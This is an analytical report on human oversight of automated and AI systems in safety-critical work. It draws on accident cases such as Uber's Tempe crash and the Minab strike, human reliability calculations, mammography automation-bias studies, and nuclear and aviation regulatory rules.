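Uber's automated driving system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it also discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Once it detected the emergency, it delayed braking for another second, a delay Uber had added to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the system did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact.

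The changing classifications were only part of the problem, because the software also discarded the earlier positions and delayed the brakes. A reviewer could have questioned these two design choices without understanding how the classifier worked, and Uber later changed both. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software identified the woman correctly and avoided the collision by braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

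The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television programme throughout the trip, and she had looked in that direction for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and avoid the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

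Investigators also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It rarely checked the video from inside the cars, yet in less than a year it had identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules, which suggests that the problem went beyond one person. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Theory predicts that people will check less in these conditions.

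Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. This conventional safety system would probably have protected the woman better than a person whose main job was to watch.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If it had also alerted her when it first changed its classification, a response that fast would have left her just enough time to stop, according to a calculation from the NTSB's braking figures. But one response to a routine alert is weak evidence of how she would have reacted, and an alert at every change might have produced so many false alarms that operators ignored them.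 A plant adviser that keeps switching between two diagnoses could instead display the recent changes, so the crew can see that the diagnosis is uncertain.

### Minab: a disputed case

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press (2026) reported that at least one US missile hit the school. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, while Iranian state media, cited by Egypt Independent, reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. OPB also cited an unnamed US official as saying that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault.

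The Pentagon had not released the findings of its full investigation as of 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Members of Congress had demanded them in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous sources, including officials.

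Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the Minab school strike. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, including alerts in the targeting software. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of a September Bloomberg report, says that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old images and excessive use of Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

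The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame. It added that Claude, an Anthropic language model, worked with Maven to help identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

Going by these reports, officials may have relied too little on the software's alerts by dismissing them, too much on its targets by accepting them without checking, or both. To tell, outside experts would need to know what the software displayed, who saw the alerts and how much time they had to check. Until the Pentagon publishes such details, Minab cannot serve as evidence of automation bias. Old data could have misled people with or without AI.

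### A recovery with time to think

On 4 November 2010, an engine broke apart on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, shortly after the aircraft left Singapore. Debris damaged several of the aircraft's systems, and the cockpit displays showed a long series of failure messages. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation, the crew kept the aircraft under control and spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures.

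The crew then used a computer program to calculate whether they could stop on the runway. It gave no result at first. The crew knew the runway was dry, so they removed the settings for a wet runway, and the program then showed that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. All 469 people on board survived without injury.

The Qantas crew had advantages over the Air France copilots: five pilots in the cockpit, an aircraft that was still controllable, and far more time. Their success is a good argument for giving operators time and help, but it does not show that they would have handled the Air France emergency better.

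### What accident reports can and cannot prove

An accident report can show in detail how a failure happened and that a safeguard did not work in practice. It is less reliable on what people were thinking. The Air France recorder did not store the speed shown on the right-hand display, in front of the copilot who was flying, so investigators could not know exactly what he saw. At Überlingen, nothing recorded the conversations around the controller's desk, and the BFU recommended that control centres install equipment to record them. The Tempe operator told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no activity.

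Hindsight makes the right choice seem more obvious than it was. Readers now know that at Three Mile Island the automatic pumps were responding correctly and the valve light was misleading, but the operators had to work out which to trust. Reconstructing events from each person's point of view can reduce this problem. Johnson (2004) did this in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, an independent re-analysis that began with a more detailed timeline for both crews and the controller.

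Hindsight can also tempt investigators to settle on a single cause. The Überlingen collision would probably not have happened if the controller had acted a minute earlier, if his visual alert or the phones had been working, or if the Tupolev crew had followed TCAS. An investigator who calls one of these the main cause is partly judging what people could reasonably have done differently.

Accident reports cannot show how often people fail, because successful interventions rarely lead to an investigation. Five failed takeovers out of 50 would be an alarming failure rate of 10 per cent, but five out of 50,000 would be a rate of 1 in 10,000. Assessors who counted only accidents would treat operators mainly as a source of error and miss the accidents that operators had prevented.

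There is especially little evidence about learned models. Tempe is a useful case, but a car's operator has seconds to respond, while a plant crew often has minutes and can consult colleagues. Investigations also take time. The official report took seven months for Three Mile Island, 20 months for Tempe, almost two years for Überlingen and just over three for Air France 447. If an AI adviser contributed to a control-room incident in 2026, the full report might not appear until 2028 or later. Plants could learn sooner by recording what their AI systems displayed, which version of the model was running and what the operators did, including when they caught an error before it caused harm.

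## Calculating the reliability of a human and an AI system together

Engineers assess a plant's risk by multiplying the frequency of each fault by the chance that the equipment and the crew will fail to deal with it. They cannot get the crew's chance of failing from accident reports, so they estimate it with human reliability analysis, a family of methods developed for crews using conventional instruments and written procedures.

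### From a base rate to a probability of error

SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, starts from a base rate of error and adjusts it for the conditions. The analyst first takes a failure from the plant's risk model, such as a crew not restoring cooling water in time after a pump stops. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, tell analysts to treat nearly every such task as a diagnosis followed by an action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from reading the instruments to deciding what to do, and has a base rate of 0.01. Action means pressing the button or turning the dial, and has a base rate of 0.001.

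The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and how the plant organises its work. An ordinary rating leaves the base rate unchanged. In the method's 2005 worksheets, high stress doubles it. For diagnosis, a poorly designed interface multiplies it by 10, and missing or misleading instruments multiply it by 50. In ordinary conditions, the total for diagnosis and action is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011, or about one failure in 90 attempts. High stress raises the total to 0.022.

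Several bad ratings together can give an impossible result. High stress (2), moderate complexity (2) and misleading instruments (50) have a combined multiplier of 200, which would make the probability of a wrong diagnosis 2. SPAR-H then uses a formula that cannot exceed 1,

*P* = *N* × *M* / (*N* × (*M* − 1) + 1),

where *N* is the base rate and *M* the combined multiplier. In this case it gives 0.67.

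These figures are less exact than they look. Two analysts may disagree about whether stress is high, and one who counts a shortage of time under both the time and stress factors will exaggerate its effect. Whaley and colleagues also suggest that analysts should not claim a human error probability below 1 in 100,000. A man in his forties has roughly a one in a million chance of dying from a heart attack in any given hour, so an analyst who claims an error probability of one in a million or lower has left out events at least as likely as the error.

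People's errors can also depend on one another. If an operator misreads a fault, a colleague looking at the same display may misread it too. SPAR-H has five levels of dependence, taken from an older method called THERP. If a person working independently would fail 1 per cent of the time, their chance of failing after someone else's related error is still 1 per cent with zero dependence, but about 6 per cent with low dependence, 15 with moderate, 50 with high and 100 with complete.

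Whaley and colleagues trace dependence to a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one task to the next. They quote a 2009 book by Spurgin, who expected actions to fail together when the diagnoses behind them use the same plant readings. New information from any source can end the dependence if it makes the crew reconsider.

The NRC has begun using a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, and has explored replacing SPAR-H with it when assessing plant events. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. This finer division could suit AI systems better, because a system that detects leaks helps with a different part of the task than one that recommends valve movements.

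### Where an AI adviser enters the calculation

SPAR-H counts software as part of the interface, so an analyst could rate an AI adviser there. The adviser is a good interface when its advice is right and a misleading one when its advice is wrong, so the analyst has to calculate the two cases separately. A good interface halves the base rate for diagnosis, which gives a total error probability of 0.006. A misleading one multiplies the base rate by 50, which gives a total of about 0.5. Neither number comes from research on AI advice. The multiplier of 50 describes faulty instruments, and a crew may be more or less inclined to believe an adviser than a gauge.

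An analyst could instead treat the operator as a person checking the adviser's work. Whaley and colleagues consider dependence likely when a human checker knows and trusts the person doing the task and does not fill in a form. An operator who has worked with a reliable adviser for years and approves its advice with one button is in much the same position. By Spurgin's criterion, the operator and the adviser are also linked whenever they use the same sensors.

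Better numbers will be hard to get. The NRC draws the error rates for its newer method from plant records, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and experts' judgement. Watkins and colleagues name dependence and errors of commission among the main gaps in the available data. An error of commission is a wrong action, as opposed to a failure to act. Acting on a machine's wrong advice is an error of commission that depends on the machine's earlier error, so it falls into both gaps.

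### A formula for joint failure

Three quantities are enough for a simple model of one decision. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's advice is wrong, *a* the chance that the operator accepts wrong advice, and *s* the chance that the operator replaces right advice with a wrong action. The decision can fail if the advice is wrong and the operator accepts it, which has a probability of *p* × *a*. It can also fail if the advice is right and the operator spoils it, which has a probability of (1 − *p*) × *s*. These cannot both happen in the same decision, so the total is

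P(failure) = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*s*.

The formula assumes that an operator who rejects wrong advice then does the right thing.

In an invented example, the AI is wrong in one of every 100 decisions (*p* = 0.01), and the operator spoils one in 200 correct recommendations (*s* = 0.005). Over 100,000 decisions, the AI gives wrong advice 1,000 times. If the operator accepts 5 per cent of it, 50 of those errors get through. The operator also spoils 495 of the 99,000 correct recommendations. The total is 545 failures, a rate of 0.00545, compared with 0.01 for the AI alone. If the operator instead accepts 60 per cent of the wrong advice, 600 errors get through and the rate rises to 0.01095, which is higher than if the AI acted alone.

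Supervision reduces failures only if *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*s* is less than *p*, which means

*a* < 1 − *s*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

In the example the limit is 0.505, so the operator has to catch nearly half of the AI's errors just to make up for the correct advice they spoil. The limit falls as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong once in 200 decisions and the operator still spoiled correct advice at the same rate, they would have to catch 99.5 per cent of its errors. If it were wrong once in 250, even an operator who caught every error would add more errors than they removed.

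A plant that would never let the AI act alone should compare the result with the error probability of its unaided crew. SPAR-H's error probability for a crew in ordinary conditions is 0.011. A crew that accepted 60 per cent of wrong advice would therefore gain almost nothing from an AI adviser that is right 99 times out of 100.

The levels of dependence in SPAR-H give possible values for *a*. The next table assumes an operator who would be wrong 1 per cent of the time when working independently.

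| Dependence of operator on AI | Wrong advice accepted (*a*) | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.010 | 0.0051 |
| Low | 0.060 | 0.0055 |
| Moderate | 0.151 | 0.0065 |
| High | 0.505 | 0.0100 |
| Complete | 1.000 | 0.0150 |

With these numbers, high dependence removes the whole benefit of supervision. An analyst who assumed independence would report half the true failure rate.

The assumption about rejected advice may also make the result look better than it is. If an operator who rejects wrong advice then chooses another wrong action one time in five, the failure rate with *a* = 0.05 rises from 0.00545 to 0.00735. The formula treats all failures as equally serious. In a plant, accepting advice to stop the emergency cooling could be far more serious than delaying a correct but minor adjustment, so an assessor should weight the two terms by their consequences.

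Estimating *a* to within 10 percentage points either way would take about 100 responses to wrong advice. An adviser that is wrong once in 100 uses would need about 10,000 uses to produce that many errors, and an update to the model could make the result obsolete. Simulator staff can script the errors instead. The Ohio State University experiment with nursing students could also supply a rough acceptance rate, if its researchers converted ratings of concern into decisions to act. Either way, the value of *a* depends on which cases the advice is wrong about.

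### Why people and machines fail on the same cases

Breast screening provides unusually detailed evidence on this point. Specialists called film readers examine X-ray images and decide whether to recall a woman for more tests. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas so that readers do not overlook them. Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ayton of City University London studied the readers and software as a single system, much as engineers study a plant with two protection channels.

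*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared 20 readers who judged 60 cases with CAD and 19 other readers who judged the same cases without it. Half the cases were cancers. The researchers chose many of these cancers because the software had missed them, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong place. Readers with CAD recalled 52 per cent of the cancers, and those without it recalled 68 per cent.

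| What the software did | Cancers recalled with the aid | Cancers recalled without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

The cancers that the software missed also tended to be harder for people to detect. Readers without the aid never saw the software's output, yet they missed 10 per cent of the cancers it had marked and 54 per cent of those it had left unmarked. Readers with the aid missed 79 per cent of the unmarked cancers. The difference of 25 percentage points between the two groups on unmarked cancers is an estimate of the software's influence, separate from the difficulty of the cases.

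That estimate is probably too high. The researchers added the group without the aid only after seeing the first group's poor results, so they could not assign readers at random. Readers with the aid also did worse on correctly marked cancers, though not significantly, so they may have been a weaker or more cautious group. But they also recalled significantly fewer healthy women whose images had no marks, which suggests that they took the absence of marks as reassurance whether or not the woman had cancer.

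To explain this, Alberdi and colleagues suggested that readers may have stopped searching too early, or may have noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Readers had reason to treat an unmarked image as evidence that there was no cancer, because the software placed about two marks on the average case and most were false alarms. Some readers did not seem to realise how often the software was failing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in an earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before.

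Later studies found a similar effect. According to *The message matters*, a 2024 paper, readers miss more cancers when the software fails to mark them than when they have no software. A control-room system that highlights likely faults could likewise make operators more likely to miss a fault when it highlights nothing.

The earlier trial is better evidence on how errors cluster, because the researchers did not select its cases for the software's mistakes. Fifty readers each judged 180 cases with and without the aid, and the aid made no significant difference on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) re-analysed the results in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, calling a cancer difficult if at least half the readers missed it without the aid. The software marked 37 of the 45 easy cancers (82 per cent) but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones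 (27 per cent).

Elsewhere the paper gives the number of correctly marked cancers as 45, not 41. Even if the four extra cancers were all difficult ones, the software would have marked only 53 per cent of that group, so the pattern would remain.

An analyst who assumed independent errors would badly underestimate how often the reader and the software both fail. Across all 60 cancers, unaided readers missed about 25 per cent and the software missed 32 per cent, so if their errors were independent, both would miss about 8 per cent. Calculating the rate separately for easy and difficult cancers gives 14 per cent. That figure does not include any influence of the software on the readers.

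The errors most likely cluster because readers and software depend on the same image. Poor-quality film or dense breast tissue hides the signs of cancer from both. In a plant, a small leak combined with a drifting radiation monitor would be hard for both an operator and an AI adviser to recognize, because they depend on the same instrument readings. Learned models can also share human errors because people often label the training examples, and a model can learn the mistakes in those labels.

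An adviser that is less accurate overall can therefore be worth choosing if it is better on the cases people find hard. Suppose a second program marked 60 per cent of the cancers in both groups. It would mark fewer cancers in total than the program in the trial, but the share missed by both readers and software would be about 10 per cent instead of 14.

Povyakalo and colleagues also found that the trial's average had hidden opposite effects. The aid raised the share of easy cancers recalled by 1.6 percentage points among 44 of the readers, but lowered the share of difficult cancers recalled by 14.5 points among the six readers who were best at telling cancers from healthy cases. The second result raises concern about expert operators, but it is weak evidence because the researchers drew the dividing lines after looking at the data. Six people picked for their good unaided results would also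 tend to do somewhat worse the next time anyway, though the researchers thought this had little influence on the result.

Clustering changes how a plant should measure *a*. In another invented example, 90 per cent of faults are easy. The adviser is wrong on 0.1 per cent of these, and operators accept 5 per cent of its wrong advice. On the hard 10 per cent of faults, it is wrong 9.1 per cent of the time and operators accept 60 per cent of its wrong advice. The adviser's overall error rate is still 0.01. If instructors scripted wrong advice on a random mix of faults, operators would accept about 10 per cent of it, and the instructors would calculate a failure rate of 0.006 with *s* at 0.005. But the adviser's real errors fall mostly on the hard faults, so operators would accept about 55 per cent of them. The true failure rate would be 0.0105, slightly worse than the AI alone.

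### A nursing model built on speed-dating data

A recent model from nursing comes close to the joint formula but leaves out one important distinction. In the main version by Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, error equals reliance multiplied by the chance that the AI is wrong:

error = *R* × (1 − *A*),

where *R* is the chance that the nurse follows the AI and *A* is the AI's accuracy. A second version adds the nurse's own mistakes when they override the AI. If *c* is the nurse's accuracy when deciding alone, then

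error = *R* × (1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*) × (1 − *c*).

The model predicts that a novice doing a complex task needs an AI system with an accuracy of about 0.89 to keep errors below 10 per cent. An experienced nurse doing a simple task needs about 0.81. If the AI system's accuracy were 0.7, the novice would make errors in about 26 per cent of complex decisions.

These predictions are based on little data. Tajima fitted the link between accuracy and reliance to nine averages from three experiments, in which 3,502 members of the public predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. The experiments measured reliance mainly by how often people's answers agreed with the AI's. With only two possible answers, a person who ignored the AI and guessed would agree with it about half the time. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and task complexity.

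The model's confidence interval for the AI accuracy that novices need is narrow, at 0.877 to 0.898, mostly because of the arithmetic. In the model, novices follow the AI about 94 per cent of the time on complex tasks, so errors can stay below 10 per cent only if the AI is wrong in less than about 10.6 per cent of cases. The narrow interval is therefore little evidence of how real nurses behave.

Both versions use the same *R* whether the AI is right or wrong, although the value of supervision depends on people treating right and wrong advice differently. Tajima tested a variation in which clinicians catch more of the wrong advice. When this halved the harm from wrong advice, the accuracy a novice needed to keep errors below 20 per cent fell from 0.78 to 0.52. The result is therefore very sensitive to how people respond to wrong advice, which the speed-dating data did not measure separately.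 Tajima cites a study of 223 doctors and nurses assessing wounds that would be a more relevant starting point, because it compared their decisions after correct and incorrect AI recommendations.

The second version makes one useful prediction. If experienced nurses are right 80 per cent of the time when they decide alone, and often override the AI on simple tasks, they will make errors in about 9 per cent of cases even with a perfect AI. This is the effect of *s* in the joint formula, and a more accurate model cannot remove it.

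### Handover as a race against time

An operator who receives advice can prevent an error by declining the advice, but one who supervises an autonomous system has to take control before the plant reaches an unsafe state. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* that high levels of automation in a nuclear plant are acceptable only if the risk during the transfer of control to the operator is acceptable.

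These engineers, from the consultancy Mott MacDonald, listed ways a transfer of control can go wrong. The machine may fail to detect that it needs help, or request it too late. The operator may take over without knowing the state of the plant, or not complete the takeover. In a 2010 incident at the American plant Arkansas Nuclear One, staff did not fully transfer a control rod from automatic to manual control, and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. Transfers in the other direction can also fail, for example if the operator keeps control during a phase that only the machine can handle safely.

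Mascherona and colleagues did not estimate how likely any of these failures are. SPAR-H offers a starting point in its time margin, which is the time available minus the time required. For a handover, the required time has three parts, and the operator succeeds only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ time available.

The time available to respond starts when the process begins to go wrong, so if the machine's request comes late, some of that time has passed before the operator knows there is a problem.

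Suppose operators take an average of 10 seconds to notice a fault, 40 to understand it and 10 to act, with standard deviations of 5, 25 and 5 seconds. If the three times are independent, the total averages 60 seconds with a standard deviation of about 26. If the total also follows a normal distribution, half of takeovers fail when operators have only the average time of 60 seconds. About 12 per cent fail when they have 90 seconds, and about 1 per cent when they have 120.

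Real results could be worse, because a few people take much longer than average to understand a strange fault. Severe faults may also leave less time and be harder to understand, in which case combining the average time available with the average time required will underestimate the risk. Halving the time to act would save only five seconds, so designers have most to gain from shortening the time to understand, for example by displaying what the system has been doing and why it needs help.

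In the joint formula for a supervised autonomous system, *a* becomes the chance that the operator does not stop an error, either because they never notice it or because they run out of time. If they notice 80 per cent of errors and finish 88 per cent of the takeovers they begin, they stop about 70 per cent of errors, and *a* is about 0.3. If the time available falls from 90 to 60 seconds, they finish only half of the takeovers and stop 40 per cent of errors, so *a* rises to 0.6. With the earlier values of *p* and *s*, the supervised system is then less reliable than the same system without supervision. Unnecessary takeovers that cause harm count towards *s*.

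### Errors that an attentive operator cannot see

Training, alertness and good displays can help only with errors that leave some sign. Suppose a level sensor on a water tank has drifted and reads too high. An AI adviser uses the reading and recommends stopping the pump that fills the tank. The operator checks the level on the screen, but that value comes from the same sensor, so it supports the advice however carefully the operator reads it.

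Let *u* be the share of the AI's errors that leave no sign in the information available to the operator before they must act, and *m* the chance that the operator misses one of the others. Then

*a* = *u* + (1 − *u*)·*m*.

Even an operator with perfect attention (*m* = 0) cannot bring *a* below *u*. In the earlier example, supervision helped only if *a* was below 0.505. If 55 per cent of the AI's errors are undetectable, no operator can meet that condition.

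The breast screening research includes probable examples. After the second group had finished, Alberdi and colleagues showed six experienced readers all 30 cancers and told them where each one was. Some readers could not see certain cancers even with a magnifying glass, and the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the images. When they left these six out, readers with the aid recalled 61 per cent of the remaining cancers and those without it 73 per cent, so the aid may also have affected decisions about cancers that people could see.

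Whether an operator can detect an error depends on what information they have and when they get it. The operator who stopped the pump might see a few minutes later that another tank downstream was emptying. If restarting the pump would still put everything right, the error was only temporarily undetectable, but if another system had already run dry, the sign would come too late. British risk tables for AI in nuclear plants separate detectable failures from undetectable ones.

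Engineers can often reduce *u* when operators cannot. Suppose another level sensor, which works on a different principle and does not feed the adviser, cuts the undetectable share from 55 to 25 per cent. An operator who misses a fifth of the detectable errors would then accept 40 per cent of all wrong advice instead of 64. Without the new sensor, even an operator who caught every detectable error would accept 55 per cent.

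## What regulators require of human oversight

A company that relies on operators to catch an AI system's errors usually has to convince a regulator that they can do so. Few of the rules it must meet mention AI. Most rules for control rooms are older than the technology, and most texts written for AI are voluntary, still in draft, or legally binding only from a future date.

| Text | Status in December 2026 |
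|---|---|
| US rules on licensed operators and control-room design | Binding |
| Part 53, the US rules for new kinds of reactor | In force, but companies may use the older rules instead |
| US guides to reviewing control rooms | Guidance |
| Joint AI paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators | No formal force |
| European concept paper on AI in aviation | Guidance, with a longer version in draft |
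| European aviation specifications for AI | Proposed |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Law, but its duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| International code for autonomous ships | Voluntary |

### American control rooms

The NRC allows only licensed operators to manipulate a power reactor's controls, and one must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Conventional automatic controllers move control rods under these rules, so the rules do not in themselves forbid a controller trained by machine learning, but a licensed operator would still have to be at the controls.

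After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required control-room designs to reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles. Two staff guides explain this requirement. NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012, covers the design process in twelve parts, from reviewing the lessons of earlier plants to monitoring crews after start-up. NUREG-0700, revised in 2020, covers the finished design, including alarms, displays and computerised procedures. An applicant may use other methods if it can show that they satisfy the regulations.

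NUREG-0711 already covers much of what an AI system would need. When designers divide the work between people and machines, reviewers check that they have accounted for the operator's duty to monitor the automation and take over if it fails, which is the leftover work that Bainbridge described. Later, crews representative of the plant's operators test the finished design in a simulator against pass criteria set in advance. The guide warns against relying on scenarios that are familiar or bound to go well, and calls for some in which automation or displays have failed.

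This is close to the joint activity testing that the Ohio State University researchers recommend. For an AI adviser, reviewers would have to ask for scenarios in which it keeps running but gives wrong advice. Even then, tests with a few crews cannot establish how often operators accept wrong advice. If six crews each received wrong advice twice and rejected it all 12 times, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

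New reactors can also be licensed under Part 53, which Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes as an optional framework for a wider range of technologies, in effect since 29 April 2026. The law firm Perkins Coie describes Part 53's staffing, training and human factors provisions as performance-based, meaning applicants show that an arrangement works instead of copying a prescribed one. Under the NRC's 2024 draft, applicants would submit a description of how people would run the plant, an analysis of which functions fall to people and which to machines, and a staffing plan with supporting evidence.

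According to Policy Risk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, the final rule allows smaller crews, remote operation and "generally licensed" operators. The 2024 draft reserved these operators for reactors that can deal with accidents without operator action. The company would train and certify the operators under an approved programme, and they would not need individual NRC licences.

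Part 53 sets lighter requirements for operators at reactors that depend less on them. An AI controller weakens the case for these lighter requirements if its errors could put the plant into a state that nobody has analysed. The company would then need a separate system to limit the controller, or an operator trained and positioned to stop it.

### The three nuclear regulators' paper

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out principles shared by the Canadian, British and American regulators. Its disclaimer states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, and a use that one regulator accepts may not satisfy the others. The paper is still the clearest sign of what the three regulators will ask for. It sorts AI systems by how autonomous they are and how serious their failure would be.

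| | AI assists a human decision | AI decides, with supervision or little human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | More freedom to deploy | Needs upkeep so that performance does not decline, and leaves less time to respond to faults |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | People can check the output first, and must do so rigorously | The AI has to work, or sturdier systems have to contain its failure |

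The two cells in the bottom row differ in whether a person has time to check the system. The regulators accept that a person may be technically able to check a system that decides for itself, but perhaps not soon enough. The same reasoning applies to some advisory systems. A system that recommends isolating a steam generator only assists the crew, but if they have one minute to respond and need five to check the recommendation, the advice in effect becomes the decision. A regulator that graded this system by its formal autonomy would set its requirements too low.

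Deciding whether a system belongs in the top row also requires care. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and finds work to cut. With less maintenance, the turbine trips more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, so the protection system has to act more often than it should.

The paper observes that reactor operators have good reasons to trust their panels. Instruments are predictable, operators can memorise the logic circuits, and a second instrument usually exposes a faulty one. A black-box model lacks these advantages. Operators may second-guess everything it does, or trust it so fully that they stop monitoring and are "no longer an effective backup". The regulators suggest alarms for questionable AI performance, conventional software as a guardrail, and training in how to recognise an AI failure, take control and give it back.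 They also want companies to consider keeping a minimum level of qualification for AI-assisted jobs to guard against skill fade.

The regulators state that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, so they expect much of the assurance to come from the surrounding design, such as conventional systems that restrict the AI's outputs to a safe range. For an AI adviser in a control room, which no specific standard covers, they would expect a company to apply the existing standards for control rooms and software, identify what those standards miss, and deal with the remaining risk. In Britain that means reducing the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

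### European levels for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a more detailed scheme, set out in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). It grades a system by how much authority the user keeps, meaning the ability to decide without the system's approval.

| Level | What the AI system does | User's authority | Human factors guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
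| 1A, augmentation | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full | Existing interface rules |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Principles for explanations |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides or acts, while the user can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full | Also covers feedback and the division of tasks |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts with some independence, and reallocates tasks with the user | Partial | Also covers shared awareness and negotiation |
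| 3A, safeguarded automation | Acts alone unless the user overrides it after an alert | Limited | Left for later |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Acts with no user involved | None | Not applicable in operation |

A system's level depends on its most advanced capability, even when it is doing something simpler. Advice that a controller must answer in 15 seconds, as in the MUFASA experiment, and advice that a planner can study all day would both be at level 1B. EASA deals with time in its objectives for explanations, which require the developer to decide when an explanation will be available and how detailed it should be, with shorter ones for urgent situations.

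EASA's most useful test of an explanation is whether it lets the user judge if the decision is appropriate. Many explanations would fail this test, including those in the used-car experiment, which did not help people catch errors. EASA also suggests, less convincingly, that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those with low trust may want more. If that trust is misplaced, the users who most need to check the system would get the least detail.

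The level 2A objectives borrow from the rule that a second person confirms certain actions in a cockpit or control room. The system must give the user feedback early enough to veto its next action. At level 2B the system also checks the user. It should detect when the user has chosen a poor plan and propose a better one, and in an emergency it should identify the cause of the problem and the likely consequences of each remedy. It should also detect poor decisions made under time pressure, possibly by recognizing stress in the user's voice. Such detection could have helped the controller at Überlingen, who did not know what instructions TCAS had given the crews. But it could also interrupt a hurried controller who is making the right decision, so a trial would need to count false interventions.

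EASA warns that more capable systems may cause more human error. It expects users to act on wrong AI output more often as systems move from level 1B to 2A and from 2A to 2B. It also expects more slips, because users will have more outputs to acknowledge and approve.

None of this is binding. The 2024 issue covers only models that stay fixed after approval, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced the optimised advice in the MAHALO trials. EASA also said it would at first accept learned models only outside the most safety-critical categories of software. In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning and level 3, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

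Formal rules are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reported that the specifications cover levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add them to the rules for each part of aviation.

Until those rules exist, pilots are better protected than controllers. A certification specification for large aircraft already requires flight decks that help crews avoid errors and manage the ones they make. European air traffic management has no equivalent for its equipment, according to the concept paper. A provider that changes its system must assess the effect on safety, and the assessment must cover the people involved, but it does not have to take a human factors perspective.

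### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies across industries and is the only one of these texts to name automation bias in law. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system, especially when it makes recommendations.

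Making operators aware of automation bias is the weakest of these remedies, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. A provider who added a warning to the screen might satisfy a narrow reading of the clause but have little effect on the bias. The general duty to make oversight effective gives regulators a basis to ask for more, such as a display that withholds its advice until the operator has named a likely cause.

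Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

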